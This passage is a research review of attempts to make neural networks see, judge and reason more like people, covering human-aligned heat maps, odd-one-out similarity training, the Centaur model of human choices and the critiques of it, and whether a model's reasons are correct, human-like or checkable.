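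For each network, they computed a gradient map and measured its rank correlation with the human map. They divided each result by 0.66 because people's maps correlate with one another only that well. The most human-like network, DenseNet121, scored 38%, a raw correlation of about 0.25. Scores fell among the more accurate networks. ConvNext had the best accuracy (85.8%) but an alignment score of only 22%, the same as BagNet33, which was 63% accurate. Only half of the networks did better than an average of all the human maps, which takes no account of the photograph but is a fair guess because people mostly click near the centre.

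Fel and colleagues then trained four networks with a loss they call the neural harmonizer:

L = λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺‖ + L_c + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

Here g is the network's gradient map and φ is the human map. Pᵢ shrinks and blurs a map to the i-th of several sizes, so that the maps are compared on the general region as well as the details. The function z rescales a map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the plus sign keeps only the parts above the mean. L_c is the ordinary classification loss, and the last term penalises large weights. Because of the rescaling, only the pattern of each map matters in the comparison, so people can mark what is relevant without specifying how large the gradients there should be.

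With this loss, a vision transformer (ViT) went from 28.7% to 72.6% alignment, and its accuracy improved by 4%. Two older networks showed similar improvements, while a fourth became much more aligned but hardly more accurate. So the trade-off was not inevitable. However, the loss directly rewards human-like gradient maps, and a network can improve on a supervised measure without changing much else, as happened with attention.

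A second experiment partly answers this. Fel and colleagues gave 199 people 550 milliseconds to decide whether a photograph showed an animal, with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible. As more pixels appeared, the harmonized ViT's accuracy rose much as people's did, while an ordinary ViT used the visible pixels less efficiently. The loss had not trained for this. But people had selected the visible pixels in a similar game, and harmonized networks had learned to rely on such pixels, so the test isn't fully independent. The gain in accuracy is also hard to attribute to the content of the maps, because the comparison was with networks trained only on labels, and in visual question answering random maps had worked as well as human ones.

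All of these networks are now old. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) tested hundreds of networks from the past decade, including 111 that labelled ImageNet about as accurately as people do. They found the same decline in alignment with human maps. They also compared networks with recordings from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. On one benchmark, networks predicted the neurons' responses better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, where the best explained roughly half of the variation. Beyond that, more accurate networks did worse. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people on ImageNet, matched the neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

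Harmonized networks predicted the activity of these neurons significantly better than ordinary networks did. Because the training used no brain data, this is the best evidence that the harmonizer changes more than heat maps. However, the result comes from the group that developed the method.

The wider claim that better networks process images less like people do is disputed. Linsley and colleagues cite studies in which the mistakes of more accurate networks had become more like people's, so networks can make more human-like mistakes even as the features they rely on become less human-like. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that networks that generalise better have representations closer to one another and to activity in the human visual cortex. It measures that activity with brain scans, which average over huge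 numbers of neurons, and ranks networks by generalisation instead of accuracy on ImageNet. Until someone applies both measures to the same networks, the decline that Fel and colleagues found shouldn't be treated as a general law.

### The odd one out

A map of important pixels shows where a network gets its information but not how it interprets that information. To study interpretation, psychologists show people three pictures and ask which is the odd one out. Someone who sees a lizard, a dog and a fern will probably pick the fern. An ordinary ViT may instead group the lizard with the fern, because its representation of lizards is close to those of some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

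Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tried to correct this. Human judgements are expensive, so they first adjusted one large network until it imitated people's choices on an existing dataset. They then used this network to label new sets of three photographs with the probability of each choice, and trained other networks to match those probabilities. Most of the training signal was therefore a model's imitation of human judgement.

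The effect was largest for broad distinctions, where the three pictures come from very different categories. This training raised one ViT's agreement with people from 36.1% to 65.7%, where guessing would match people's choices a third of the time. The human participants agreed with one another only 61.9% of the time. A network can exceed that figure because its score depends on matching the majority's choice, which is easier to predict than one person's. The aligned networks also tended to be less certain where people took longer to answer. On the broad distinctions, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

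These networks also became more useful. When they learned new categories from a single labelled picture of each, their accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong, it improved by up to 9.5 percentage points. These results are more encouraging than most of those for highlights or written explanations, even though the people in these experiments gave no reasons for their choices. Those choices may have helped because they contain information about categories that ordinary labels leave out, such as that a lizard is more like a dog than like a fern.

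A network and a person can still pick the same odd one out for different reasons. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) took 4.7 million human choices and 20 million choices computed from VGG-16, an older image network, and looked for a small set of properties, or dimensions, that would predict each. They found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Raters judged that most of the human dimensions concerned meaning, such as being food or being a tool. Far more of the network's dimensions were visual, such as being round or green, or mixed the visual with the meaningful. Four other networks had the same visual bias. Some of the network's dimensions seemed to match human ones, but a direct comparison showed that the match was only approximate.

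Mahner and colleagues studied networks without the extra training on human judgements, so their results don't show how aligned networks make their choices. Applying the same analysis to a network before and after alignment would be a good test. If its dimensions shifted from visual properties to meaning, alignment would have made its choices match people's for something like the same reasons.

### Predicting ten million choices

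The most ambitious attempt to capture human behaviour is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They converted 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, into text. A transcript might describe two slot machines and continue "You press <<C>> and get –8 points." They then trained Llama 3.1 70B on these transcripts, scoring only its predictions of what participants pressed.

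On participants it had not seen, Centaur's average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without this training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models. It beat the psychologists' models in every experiment but one. It also did better when the story changed from spaceships to magic carpets, when a two-option task gained a third option, and in a study of logical reasoning, which the training data did not cover.

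People respond more slowly when they are less sure, and Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in their response times. Llama's uncertainty accounted for 75%, and that of the psychologists' models for 77%. Centaur's internal activity also predicted brain scans of people making choices better than Llama's did. For brain scans of people reading sentences, Centaur's advantage over Llama was tiny and barely significant.

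In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu argue that much of Centaur's advantage over the psychologists' models comes from patterns in people's earlier choices. Centaur beat those models even without any description of the task, but on other tasks it did worse than them when it was not given the earlier choices.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts for the four tasks where Centaur had done best. When they removed the instructions, or replaced them with a command to always answer J, Centaur still predicted people's responses better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks. When they removed everything except the sequence of buttons pressed, it still outperformed those models on two. They conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical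 cues.

The test with the false order is less damaging than it seems, because Centaur learned to predict participants, not to obey instructions. The transcript showed that participants were not pressing J every time, so a sensible person asked to guess their next choice would also disregard the order. Without instructions, the transcript still gave the options and the points, so a reader could work out much of the task. The test with only button presses is harder to answer. People do tend to repeat or alternate their choices, so this is a real feature of human behaviour. But a model that predicts the next press from the previous ones is not weighing the rewards, as the participants presumably were. Centaur did predict significantly better with the true instructions, so it must use them as well as the previous presses.

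Other critics distinguish predicting behaviour from explaining it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that if outputs are the only test, a system that thinks and one that doesn't can get the same score. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a step towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". The brain scans partly answer these objections because they provide evidence about Centaur's representations rather than its outputs, but they don't provide evidence about the steps it takes.

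A more practical test is whether a network shares human limits. People forget, whereas a transformer can look back at every word of its input. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. The critique *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues more generally that the model lacks the most basic constraints on human cognition, and so behaves implausibly under simple changes to an experiment. Centaur's success with response times doesn't contradict this, because a model can capture which choices take people longer in ordinary experiments and still go wrong outside them.

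### Reasons for other people's gambles

Centaur gives no reasons for its predictions. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, wanted a model that would. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model, problems such as a choice between $27 for certain and a gamble that pays $25 with a probability of 90% and $92 with a probability of 10%. The model wrote out its reasoning and then predicted what share of people would take each option. Its main reward was

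R = 1 − |o − p|

where o is the share it predicted for the second option and p is the share of people who chose it. About 71% of people took the gamble, so a prediction of 65% would earn 0.94. The reward took no account of what the reasoning said, and people supplied only choices, not explanations.

After training, the model's predictions for new problems were typically off by about 12 percentage points. Two versions that learned to predict the shares without writing any reasoning were about as accurate. The most common ideas in the reasoning were expected value (the average payoff, $31.70 for this gamble) and people's dislike of risk.

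To see whether the reasoning reflected the data, Zhu and colleagues replaced the human choices with those of an imaginary chooser who always takes the higher expected value. The reasoning soon focused on calculating and comparing expected values, but it still occasionally mentioned dislike of risk, which played no part in the new data. They suspect this happened because the prompt still described human choices. They also swapped reasoning between the original and trained models, and the results suggest that better reasoning contributed to better predictions. A weaker model, Gemma-2-2B, failed to compare expected values in its reasoning, and its predictions were worse than those of versions trained without reasoning.

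This is fairly good evidence that the written text responds to the data and helps the model predict, but much weaker evidence about how the people thought. Zhu and colleagues compare the training to learning to reason like a psychologist, and a psychologist can predict a crowd's choices by calculating expected values that nobody in the crowd calculated. Since models without reasoning predicted equally well, accuracy doesn't show that the explanation is true. The explanations also probably come from theories the model had already read. Zhu and colleagues doubt that this training would have led a model to invent prospect theory, the best-known account of how people treat gains and losses, if the model had never encountered it. The reasoning is therefore a source of hypotheses to test on people.

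### Useful patterns that mean nothing to people

So far, the goal has been human-like processing. But a network can also perform well using methods that no person uses, and two well-known results suggest that training will often produce such methods.

The first concerns adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people don't notice, but enough to change a network's answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, built a training set from such images. For instance, they altered a picture of a dog until a network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". The labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained only on these images could classify unaltered pictures far better than chance. The faint patterns that fooled the first network must therefore carry real information about what cats look like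 in photographs, even though people can't see it.

A network's strange features predict well on new images from the same source, but so do shortcuts, so this doesn't show that the features are as legitimate as ours, as is sometimes claimed. They also stop working as soon as someone tampers with them. Training on human maps may reduce a network's dependence on these features, since Linsley and colleagues report that harmonized networks responded to adversarial changes in a more human-like way.

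The second result comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in 2025. DeepSeek trained a pretrained language model with reinforcement learning, using rewards that depended on whether the final answer was correct and the output had the right format. This stage of training included no worked solutions by people. The model's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%, and it learned to write longer reasoning and to recheck its work.

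The model was pretrained on a great deal of human reasoning, so it did not learn mathematics without human help. But it then improved enormously without people demonstrating the solutions, although its reasoning became harder to read. When DeepSeek rewarded a later model for not mixing languages, that model's reasoning became easier to follow, but its accuracy fell slightly.

### Correct, human and checkable reasons

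Whether a network should reason like a person depends on what we want from its reasons. A reason is correct if it really bears on the answer, so that a model relying on it stays right when circumstances change. It is human if people use it or would offer it. It is checkable if a person can find out whether it is true, whether it supports the answer and whether the model relied on it.

A reason can have any of these properties without the others. A network might detect a disease from a texture in a scan that no doctor looks at but that is an excellent sign of the disease. Linsley and colleagues, who want more human-like networks for studying the brain, accept that other strategies may be very valuable in biomedical imaging. Human reasons can also be bad. As a model of human behaviour, Centaur had to learn people's mistakes along with their good choices, but a financial adviser shouldn't copy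 those mistakes. People can also be unable to check their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were influenced by the position of the stockings but denied it. And a bad reason can be easy to check, as with the model that refuses any request containing the word "bomb".

Much of the case for human-like reasons is that people can check them. People can follow a familiar kind of argument, notice a false step and guess where the argument will fail. This matters most when nobody can look up the right answer. But reasons can be checkable without being human-like. For example, a computer can verify a formal proof line by line even if no mathematician would have thought of it.

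*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on which kinds of resemblance help people understand a network. The study extracted thousands of features from six vision transformers, where a feature is a pattern of internal activity that responds to one kind of content. Participants saw nine pictures to which a feature responded strongly, with heat maps showing where, and then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new picture. On a scale where chance is 50, participants scored 86 for an ordinary network trained on labels and about 71 for DINOv2 and SigLIP, two newer and more general networks. More accurate networks were not reliably easier or harder to understand.

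A network's score had a correlation of only 0.14 with its agreement with human maps of where to look, but 0.84 with its agreement with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass. This suggests that the training used by Muttenthaler and colleagues, which improved the second kind of agreement, might improve people's understanding more than the harmonizer would. However, the correlations come from only six networks, none trained in either way.

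The best predictor, at 0.91, was how strongly a feature's responses were concentrated in a small part of the picture. Developers can encourage this without human data, and DINOv3, whose training does so, scored 79.6. Participants' impressions were a poor guide. They were most confident when describing DINOv2's features in words, although they had been worst at predicting where those features would respond. Knowing where a feature responds also doesn't mean one can foresee a network's mistakes. In his thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) reports that heat maps helped real users spot biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones.

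Binz and colleagues tried another way to get a checkable reason. They left the predictor, Centaur, unchanged and looked for a simple rule that matches it. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them well. Given the data, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule scored 181.7 on a measure of misfit that also penalises complexity, compared with 72.5 for Centaur.

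The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In one, a participant chose a product with two good ratings over one with three, apparently because the most reliable expert had preferred it. When they replaced the strict order of the rule's two steps with a weighted average, the new rule scored 71.7, as good as Centaur. Anyone can read this rule and test it on new participants. Centaur may not make its predictions this way, so the rule doesn't make Centaur easier to check, but people who only need a good account of the choices can use the rule instead.
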